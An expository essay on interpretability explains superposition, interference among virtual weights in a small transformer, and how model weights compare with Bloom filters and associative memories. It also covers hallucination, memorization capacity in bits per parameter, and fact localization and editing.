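Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found short, reliable rules for very few of the weights in dense models. One likely reason is that a dense model represents more properties of a text, which interpretability researchers call features, than its layers have dimensions, so a single weight takes part in many unrelated connections. A feature could be "this text is in French", and a network usually represents it as a direction in its activations. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration of this in trained networks, though the idea is older.

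### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in a vector of two numbers. If the features are equally common and equally important, the best way to share the space is to point them 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a set of active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

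| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

B and C aren't active, but they read −0.5 because their directions overlap with A's. The ReLU removes this interference when only one feature is active. When two are active, each reads half of what it should. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that no way of reading the stored vector could distinguish the last row from the case where nothing is active, because the vector is the same in both.

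Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features are active together. Let each feature be active, with value 1, on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others. Two active features cause a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and three cause an error of 3. The average error is therefore

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p).

The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and always read C as 0, which gives an average error of p. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015 and dropping C gives an error of 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each is active half the time, sharing is slightly worse than dropping C. Most properties of text are rare. For example, few passages are in French, and fewer mention a particular neurotransmitter.

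Without the ReLU, the −0.5s would also count as errors, and sharing would have an average error of 1.5p(1 + p), which is worse than dropping C however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks learned the two most important ones and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, networks with a ReLU began to store more of them in overlapping directions, but purely linear networks never did. The trained networks also learned small negative biases, which let the ReLU remove weak positive interference as well as negative interference.

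From these results, Elhage and colleagues proposed that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one in which every feature has its own neuron. They tentatively defined a feature in a similar way, as a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. Researchers still have no settled definition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) suggests defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations, meaning the set of directions, together with a record of when each is active, that takes the least information to write down. On artificial data, this measure identified the correct number of features.

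Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, two features at right angles can lie at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features do not overlap, and rotating the axes separates them.

Interference can also be useful. *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly used features that occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks that store correlated features so that the interference between them reinforces the signal. If two features usually occur together, a positive overlap makes each one evidence for the other.

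### How weights come to share dimensions too

The triangle can also be seen as a very small circuit meant to pass each feature on unchanged. Its virtual weights are the direct effects of the features on one another, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. If the columns of W are the three directions, the virtual weights are the nine entries of WᵀW. The three that connect a feature to itself are 1, which is correct, but the six that connect different features are −0.5 instead of 0.

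So six stored numbers yield nine virtual weights. Six of these are unwanted, and deleting a parameter wouldn't remove them. For example, if the 0.87 in B's direction were set to zero, B and C would both read 0.25 when only B is active. Better training couldn't fix all nine weights either, because any three directions in two dimensions have some combination that adds up to zero, and the circuit can't pass that combination on.

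A matrix between two layers has the same problem at both ends. Suppose an earlier layer stores A, B and C as above, a later layer stores P, Q and R in the same three directions, and the task requires only one connection, of strength 1, from A to P. A 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere can provide it. But its virtual weights are 1 from A to P, −0.5 for the four pairs that include only one of A and P, and 0.25 for the four pairs that include neither. The general rule, from Anthropic's May 2023 note, is that the interference between two connections is the overlap of their starting points multiplied by the overlap of their end points. Here, B to Q gets (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25.

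If the task also needs connections from B to Q and from C to R, the matrix can be the sum of three such patterns:

| Entry of the matrix | From A to P | From B to Q | From C to R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Every parameter in this matrix combines contributions from at least two connections. The zero in the top right corner is the sum of two contributions that cancel, although it looks like a missing connection.

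The contributions of different connections to a weight don't always add up like this. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe a network that has to double two features, which share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. Adding a contribution of 2 for each would give 4, which is wrong. They suspect that the stored weight is sometimes closer to the maximum of the contributions than to their sum. If so, it may be impossible, even in principle, to divide a parameter's value among the connections it serves.

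### Toy models with a known answer

Researchers at Anthropic were already concerned about interference between weights before they published *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) then saw signs of it in a one-layer transformer language model from which they extracted features. Each feature had a virtual weight to every token in the vocabulary. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. Its weights to tokens that made sense overlapped in size with its weights to tokens that didn't.

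Nobody knows what the weights between features in a language model ought to be, so Olah and colleagues built toy models in which they did know. The first had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2 per cent of the time. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself were useful, and the other 9,900 were interference. When the team trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Useful and interference weights were also easy to tell apart by size.

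The second toy model had to imitate a known network with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, using only 16 dimensions in between. The known network has roughly 200 connections, while the toy model's 4,096 parameters determine 128 × 128 = 16,384 virtual weights. This model was harder to read than the first because its real and interference weights overlapped in size, as in the base64 feature, and no cutoff could separate them.

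The toy models allow two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss. A weight of 0.9 that should be 1 contains some interference by the first definition but is a useful weight by the second. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a large model, because ten million features would have a hundred trillion pairs.

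Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that take less compute, such as how often the two features are active together. These worked fairly well at finding the weights that matter most to the loss, but less well at finding all the useful ones. One such measure multiplies each virtual weight by statistics of joint activity. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the result can be very different from the original weight and depends on the texts used to compute the statistics.

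The evidence from the toy models is preliminary. Olah and colleagues call their note informal and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. They also stopped training some of the models early because this made them look more like real models. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) partly replicated this work by rebuilding the second toy model, though they had to freeze its first matrix to get the same behaviour. They then used gradient descent to rank all its virtual weights by importance. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so at least some of the interference was harmful and removable.

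### A language model written out in full

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies the question in a trained language model, the small transformer that completes ACETYLCHOLINE. The model is a good test case because its vocabulary fixes what the tokens are, and its 4,096 tokens have to overlap in a stream of 256 dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a bound showing that even in the best arrangement of 4,096 equally long directions in 256 dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions is about 0.06.

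The MLP was less convenient, because its neurons tend to be polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced it with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping few of its units active at a time. These units are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers treat them as features. Each feature has one direction for reading from the stream and another for writing to it, which makes its connections simple to calculate. Shi and colleagues explain that the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one is its activation, which varies with the text, multiplied by a fixed virtual weight. They add that this weight describes the transcoder, and describes the original model only as far as the transcoder imitates it.

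The team then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. There are 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and 4,096 transcoder features.

| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| From the current token or its position to a logit | 5,120 × 4,096 = 20,971,520 |
| From the current token or its position to a feature | 5,120 × 4,096 = 20,971,520 |
| From a feature to a logit | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |
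| From an attended token or position to a logit, for 4 heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83,886,080 |
| From an attended token or position to a feature, for 4 heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83,886,080 |
| From a pair of tokens or positions to an attention score, for 4 heads | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 = 104,857,600 |
| Total | 331,350,016 |

The model's 2.9 million parameters have become about 331 million virtual weights, each connecting two identifiable units. The expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, as long as a correction compensates for the transcoder's errors.

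For the token "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, each of the three routes to the logits gives its highest score to a wrong token. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct route, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP, which would make ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" gets a high combined score only because all three routes score it fairly high. The direct route includes the effect of the token's position, and without that effect the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

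### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson measure two things about each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate this as the average KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

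where s is the activation of the source (1 if the current token is "IN", for instance, and 0 otherwise) and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. Suppose w is 2 and "IN" is the current token once in every 1,000. If the model typically gives the target a probability of 0.1 after "IN", the effectiveness is 0.00018. If it gives the target 0.0001, the effectiveness is about 900 times smaller, although the weight is the same. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the rest of the network makes its target very unlikely.

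Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. In the same example, with p at 0.1, removing the weight raises the loss by about 1.91 when the target token comes next and lowers it by about 0.09 when any other token does. The weight is therefore helpful on average only if the target follows "IN" more than about 4.5 per cent of the time. Since "utions" never follows "IN", the weight to it can only do harm.

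The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalized endings that "IN" could plausibly have.

The weight to "utions" is the dot product of two vectors that also determine thousands of other connections. Turner, Wu and Batson argue that there would be no reason for it to be large if training could have set each virtual weight separately. The weight therefore doesn't represent a false belief about English. The weight to "E" is the same kind of dot product, but there was a reason for training to keep it large.

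Other units in the model show how unreliable size is as a guide:

- A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness changes little.
- A feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. These are ineffective or harmful.
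- A feature that responds to new lines in computer code gets its largest positive inputs from the token's position. But attention brings in position signals that almost exactly cancel them. The inputs that matter are negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to those.

Even the right weights can mislead when read one at a time. For the new-line feature, neither of the two position inputs explains anything without the other.

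Both measures depend partly on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding the same amount to every weight from "IN" to the logits would not change the predictions, because the softmax's output depends only on the differences between logits, but it would change the effect of setting one of those weights to zero. It is also impossible to remove just one virtual weight from the original model, because the vectors that produce it also produce thousands of others.

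### How much of the expanded model is needed

The most effective virtual weights are overwhelmingly helpful. In a sample of 1,111, the most helpful weight in each of the six groups had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective weights did almost nothing.

Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. The full model's loss on new text was 3.38.

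| Share of virtual weights removed | Number left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by only about 1 per cent, so most of the virtual weights are dispensable. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage. But 50 million weights is still 17 times the model's parameter count. When the team removed 99 per cent of the virtual weights, leaving about as many as the model has parameters, the predictions became much worse.

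To see whether a better ranking could do more, the team estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen virtual weights over a billion tokens each. Of these, 47.6 per cent had positive mean helpfulness. If nearly half of all virtual weights are helpful, any short list will leave out some helpful ones, however the weights are ranked.

That percentage may overstate how dense the model is. About 13 per cent of the sampled weights had no effect at all, so if each of the rest had been equally likely to help or harm, about 44 per cent of the sample would have been helpful. Many of the measured effects are also extremely small. Tens of per cent of the weights have a helpful effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero, but with a billion tokens even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

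The result is different if weights count in proportion to how much they help. The most helpful 2.43 per cent of weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness in the sample, and the most helpful 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. In the whole model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. These figures assume that the effect of removing many weights equals the sum of the effects of removing each one, which is unlikely, and nobody has calculated helpfulness for all 331 million weights to check.

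### A better basis, or no sparse description

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the problem is the basis, the set of units between which they calculated the weights. A model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. Suppose each of 100 tokens that end a word makes each of 100 tokens that begin a word more likely by the same amount. Connecting the tokens directly takes 10,000 weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 201: 100 to recognize the endings, one to connect the two units and 100 to promote the beginnings. All 10,000 weights in the first version are helpful, so removing interference would not simplify it.

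The units they used could also be improved. Some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". In one example, features for the word "red" are combinations of a few polysemantic neurons. A transcoder's features may therefore differ less from neurons than the transcoder's size suggests.

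However, better transcoder features could make only some of the virtual weights sparse, because nearly two thirds of them connect tokens, positions, attention scores and logits without passing through a feature. To make those sparse, researchers would have to group the tokens themselves, as in the example, or find better units for attention.

The other possibility is that the model has no sparse description, at least none that keeps its full accuracy. Language has some strong regularities, such as capital letters following capital letters, and many weak ones. Each token has a slightly different set of likely successors, and a model that predicts well has to capture some of those differences. Grouping tokens would cover what they have in common, but the exceptions would still have to be listed one by one. Such a model would have a long list of weights that each help a little, but so would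 a model with a simple structure that was examined in the wrong basis.

Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that language models imitate larger, sparser networks. The toy models can't settle whether this is true, because they imitated sparse networks that the researchers had designed. Correlated features also complicate the hypothesis, since some of the overlap between them may be useful information that a clean separation would lose. Searching for a better basis is still reasonable because success would be easy to recognize, as researchers could discard the vast majority of the weights and barely change the predictions. Failure would be harder to interpret, because there would always be more bases to try.

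The answer also depends on how much accuracy a reader will give up. If about 8 million weights account for 90 per cent of the helpfulness, as estimated, the description would be nearly three times as long as the list of parameters, but each entry would connect two units that a person might be able to name.

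## Weights as a memory, compared with Bloom filters and other data structures

Turner, Wu and Batson's small transformer has 331 million virtual weights but only 2.9 million parameters, because each parameter takes part in many connections. Programmers have similarly stored information in shared bits since 1970, when Burton Bloom described the Bloom filter, a compact record of a set, such as the words in a dictionary. A Bloom filter is simple enough that we can work out exactly what each bit stands for.

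### A Bloom filter step by step

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all 0 at the start, together with k hash functions. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any item into a position between 1 and m, in a way that looks random. To store an item, the program computes its k positions and writes a 1 at each. To check an item later, it computes the same positions. If any holds a 0, the item was certainly not stored. If they all hold a 1, the program reports that the item was stored, but this can be wrong.

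Suppose a Bloom filter has 10 bits and 3 hash functions. The word "cat" sets the bits at positions 2, 5 and 9, and "dog" sets those at 3, 5 and 8. If "fox" hashes to 2, 3 and 8, the filter will wrongly report that "fox" is in the set, because "cat" set the bit at position 2 and "dog" set the other two. "Cat" can't be deleted by clearing positions 2, 5 and 9, because "dog" also uses position 5.

The rate of such false positives follows from counting. One write misses a given position with probability 1 − 1/m. Storing n items takes kn writes, so the position still holds a 0 afterwards with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). An item outside the set passes the check only if all k of its positions hold a 1:

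false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

For a filter with 1,000 bits and 7 hash functions, this gives:

| Items stored | Share of bits that are 1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 75% | 14% |
| 400 | 94% | 64% |

The best number of hash functions is (m/n) ln 2, which leaves about half the bits at 1. For 100 items, the formula gives 6.9. For 200 items, 3 or 4 hash functions would be better than 7, but the false-positive rate would still be about 9 per cent.

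With 100 items in the filter, about half of any item's bits also serve some other item. Clearing one item's seven bits would delete, on average, about five of the other 99 items. No bit is reserved for one item, but each bit still has an exact meaning. A 0 at position 5 means that no item in the set goes to position 5, and a 1 means that at least one does. When the program wrongly reports "fox", all three bits it checked are correct. The mistake comes from treating them as evidence of "fox" when other items set them.

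### Memories made of connections

A Bloom filter is closer to a neural network than it looks. Kleyko, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Autoscaling Bloom Filter*, write each item as a vector of m entries, with a 1 at its k positions and 0 elsewhere. Adding up the vectors of all the stored items gives a counting Bloom filter, and replacing every positive count with 1 gives the ordinary kind. Checking an item means taking the dot product of its vector with the filter and seeing whether the result is k. A single neuron could do this, with the filter's bits as its weights and a threshold of k. (Kleyko and colleagues also describe Bloom filters as a special case of neural networks, though in their version each position is a neuron.)

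The counts let a program delete an item by subtracting its vector. Each item in a counting filter therefore has its own pattern of change but no position of its own, like the items in the two-weight unit that stored two answers.

*Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposes memories that return one pattern when given another. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) works out the mathematics of one of these, the Associative Net. It is a grid in which N input lines cross N output lines, with an on-off switch at every crossing. Each pattern activates M of the N lines.

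1. To store a pair of patterns, turn on every switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. Switches that are already on stay on.
2. To recall the second pattern, activate the input lines of the first, and count the switches that are on where those lines cross each output line.
3. An output line fires if its count reaches M.

After R pairs, the share of switches that are on is p = 1 − e^(−RM²/N²), and an output line that should stay silent fires with probability p^M. This has the same form as the Bloom filter's false-positive rate, with M in place of k. With a million lines each way and 20 active lines per pattern, half the switches are on after about 1.7 billion pairs, and each recall then includes about one wrong line. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) considers a single neuron with such switches that must tell familiar patterns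 from new ones. The paper's formula for false recognition is exactly the Bloom filter's if an item's k positions are all different.

Willshaw calculated that a very large net can hold up to ln 2, or about 0.69, bits of retrievable information per switch. The net survives damage if it holds fewer pairs and uses a lower threshold. By his figures, a net with a million input lines and a million output lines can hold about 2 billion pairs when intact, and about 39 million if it has lost half of its active switches at random.

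The linear associative memory uses ordinary numbers instead of switches, which makes it more like a matrix in a language model. It stores pairs of vectors, a key v and a value u, by adding up their outer products:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Entry (a, b) of W is therefore a sum with one term for each pair, namely coordinate a of the value times coordinate b of the key. If the keys have length 1, multiplying W by the first key gives

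Wv₁ = u₁ + (v₂·v₁)u₂ + … + (vₙ·v₁)uₙ

which is the correct value plus a share of every other value, in proportion to the overlap between the keys. Keys at right angles would remove these extra terms, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them.

In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked how many random pairs fit if the correct value only has to score higher than every other. The correct score is about 1. Each wrong score is random, with a typical size of √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times that size. The correct value should therefore score highest as long as d² is larger than about 2n ln n. They proved that this is the exact limit for very large memories, and that no other way of choosing W can exceed it. With d = 256, the limit is about 4,000 pairs in 65,536 weights, or one pair for every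 16 or 17 weights.

The plain sum of outer products doesn't seem to reach the limit. Barnfield and colleagues needed about four times as many weights to guarantee that it works. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain how trained weights do better. In the plain sum, the correct scores vary widely, so some are much higher than they need to be while others fall below a competing score. The trained matrix raises each correct score to just above its strongest competitors. What one pair adds to a weight then depends on all the other pairs, so we can no longer read the weight as a simple sum with one term per pair.

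### Confident false recognitions

As a Bloom filter overfills, it still accepts every stored item, but it also accepts more items that are not in the set. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that language models hallucinate, or confidently produce falsehoods, partly for the same reason. Their theory concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, and are rare among plausible claims of the same kind. A model has a limited number of bits for these facts and must give every claim a confidence x between 0 and 1. The penalty is −ln x for a true claim and −ln(1 − x) for a false one.

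Guo and Li prove that the best strategy for a model short of memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, give a fraction q of false claims that same confidence, and give the other false claims zero confidence. No confidence cutoff can then remove the accepted false claims without also removing the facts. This strategy needs log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so at 7 bits per fact, q is 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. The Bloom filter with 100 items needs 10 bits per item for that rate, so its efficiency is also about 69 per cent.

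A "reverse Bloom filter", which might lose facts but would never accept a falsehood, would need far more memory than a Bloom filter. In one experiment, the facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Picking these out exactly from all 26¹⁵ possible strings takes about 58 bits per string, and longer strings would take more. A filter that accepts one in 128 falsehoods needs 7 bits per string, however many possible strings there are.

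Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize these strings. Most false strings got a confidence near zero, but some got as high a confidence as the true ones, as the theory predicts. The models used about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. They also fine-tuned an existing language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 made-up ID numbers or real ISBNs, and it used 14 to 22 per cent more than the minimum. This is good evidence that trained networks can make errors of this kind when memory is limited.

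This is weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations, because these models judged complete strings, whereas a chatbot usually has to produce an answer. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) extends the theory to generation and finds a similar trade-off between recalling facts and hallucinating. A model can also answer wrongly because its training data never included the fact. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates this cause from limited memory and states that compression does not fully explain hallucination.

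The stage of training also affects the errors a model makes. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyzed a simplified attention model that learns facts made up of a subject, a relation and an answer. Early in training, its answers depend only on the relation. If the question were about the capital of France, for example, the model would spread its probability over capitals in general, so it could give a wrong capital long before its memory is full.

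### Where the comparison breaks down

A Bloom filter's hash functions scatter similar items, so "cat" and "cats" share no more positions than any other two words. A language model gives them similar vectors, and its errors tend to resemble the truth. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes a memory that is closer to a language model, in which stored patterns interfere and the memory settles on a new pattern that resembles them but matches none.

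Some kinds of Bloom filter do take similarity into account, though. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) describes attention heads that test whether a token has already appeared in the text. Their false positives become rarer as the token's embedding gets further from those of the earlier tokens, as in a "distance-sensitive" Bloom filter. These heads keep track of the current text, so they don't show that the model stores facts this way. *A neural theory for counting memories* proposes that insect brains use a related structure that counts how often a stimulus has occurred and treats noisy versions of it as the same stimulus.

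Language models also lose things they have learned, which an ordinary Bloom filter can't do because its bits only change from 0 to 1. In Guo and Li's theory, keeping false positives at 1 in 128 takes about 5.8 bits per fact instead of 7 if the memory may lose one fact in ten. Barrett and van Rossum point out that when connections have only a limited range of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones.

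The most important difference is that a language model can be right about things it never stored. Network A, the small network that learned about animals, correctly accepted "Cats have legs" without training on it. A Bloom filter storing the true sentences Network A was trained on would almost certainly reject it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which it may have memorized from its training text or worked out.

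Other analogies handle some of these points better:

| Analogy | Do items share storage? | Result for an item that is not stored | Correct answers about new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value store | No | "Not found" | No |
| Bloom filter | Yes | Usually "no", sometimes a false "yes" | No |
| Linear associative memory | Yes | A mixture of stored values | Only if the key is close to a stored one |
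| Hologram | Yes | Mostly noise | No |
| Lossy compression | Often | Depends on the method | Yes, if a rule that saves space also covers them |
| Language model | Yes | Often a plausible answer | Often |

People look things up in a language model as they would in a key-value store, such as a table of countries and capitals. But a key-value store keeps each entry separate and can report that an entry is missing. Some space-saving versions don't store the keys and return an arbitrary value for an unknown key, which is more like a hallucination.

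A hologram spreads a record of a scene over a photographic plate, so part of the plate can still reproduce the scene. This made it a popular model of memory in the 1960s. Willshaw found that a linear memory based on the hologram recalled random signals poorly, and that simpler devices with thresholds did better. The comparison captures shared storage and resistance to damage, but not much else.

Lossy compression is the only one of these that helps explain generalization. Morris and colleagues use the fact that any model that predicts text can also compress it, because a token with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. They measure memorization of an item by how much more the model shortens its description than general knowledge of such data would. When they trained models on increasingly large collections of text, the models memorized individual passages until they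 reached capacity. Beyond that point, they memorized less about each passage and predicted new text better. This may be because a rule shared by many passages takes less room than the passages do. However, this describes the parameters as a whole and doesn't show what any one of them contributes.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge fits in a model by training it on made-up biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, described in varying sentences. These details contain about 48 bits of information per person, not counting the name. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, one person's details take up the equivalent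 of 24 parameters.

Morris and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other experiments have given lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach with random labels. Guo and Li's fine-tuning experiment and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) both used LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it.

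| Source | What the model stored | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 |
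| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Guo and Li | ID numbers and ISBNs, in an adapter | 0.17 to 0.27 |

Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from the data and the amount of training. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn English sentences, while Morris and colleagues count every random token. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer: a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, which repeated each sequence in a set of 16,000 about 128,000 times. Both capacity estimates are lower bounds, because better training might store more.

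The counting method can matter even more. In one of the LoRA experiments, training shortened the description of a random sequence from 1,068 bits to about 840. But the method counts only savings below the 704 bits that the sequence contains, so the measured capacity was zero.

There may also be no single number of bits that a parameter stores. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that the estimates of 2 and 3.6 hold for particular dataset sizes. In its experiments, the width a transformer needs to memorize a dataset perfectly grew only with the logarithm of the number of items, which would mean that each parameter stored more bits as datasets grew over the range tested. This can't continue indefinitely, since a 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits.

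Trained models use only a fraction of the digits in their parameters, and the later digits mostly don't affect the information a model stores. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity by only 9 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained parameters to 8 bits without losing any facts, although rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

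How much of this capacity holds useful facts depends on the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. When they put a special marker at the start of each useful passage, it stored half as much as without the junk. Real models learn from mixed text in which many facts are rare, which may be why estimates of the size needed for real knowledge vary so much. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters.

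Two bits per parameter is an average, and it doesn't mean that each parameter holds two bits of some fact. In the linear associative memory, a pair takes up the equivalent of 16 or 17 weights, but adding its outer product generally changes all 65,536.

### Whether a fact has an address

An item in a Bloom filter has an exact address, its k positions, even though none of those positions is reserved for it. A fact in a language model might also have an address even if no parameter is reserved for it.

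In 2021, Geva and colleagues described the MLP as a key-value memory. On this view, each neuron's incoming weights are a key that matches certain inputs, and its outgoing weights are the value that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues then looked for individual facts in 2022 with a method they call causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save all the activations.
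2. Add noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" and run it again, so that the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved activation restored, and see how far the probability recovers.

As *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) recounts, recall depended disproportionately on a few MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues treated such an MLP's second matrix as a linear associative memory, and their editing method, ROME, replaces one association in it. If k is the vector of neuron outputs for the Eiffel Tower and v is the new value, the simplest update of this kind is

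W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other key k′, the output changes by (v − Wk) times (k·k′)/(k·k), so if k·k′ is a tenth of k·k, the output changes by a tenth as much. The update alters the weights leading out of every neuron that is active for the Eiffel Tower. If 100 neurons were active in an MLP the size of the small transformer's, the update would change 25,600 weights for a single fact.

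A successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made, because the new value may override information from elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well edits at that layer worked. Tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. Editing several layers at once made little difference to this result.

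Later work has confirmed the tracing pattern, but that difficulty remains. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Tracing pointed to the same place as in ordinary models, the MLPs of the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a range of layers can be a good place to edit facts in general even if tracing a particular fact barely helps in choosing where to edit it.

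Transformers can also store facts outside their MLPs. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store a full table of facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP, as long as the part it uses has enough parameters. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLPs from their models, the models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. So if ordinary models keep many facts in their middle MLPs, they do so because of how they train, not because the architecture requires it.

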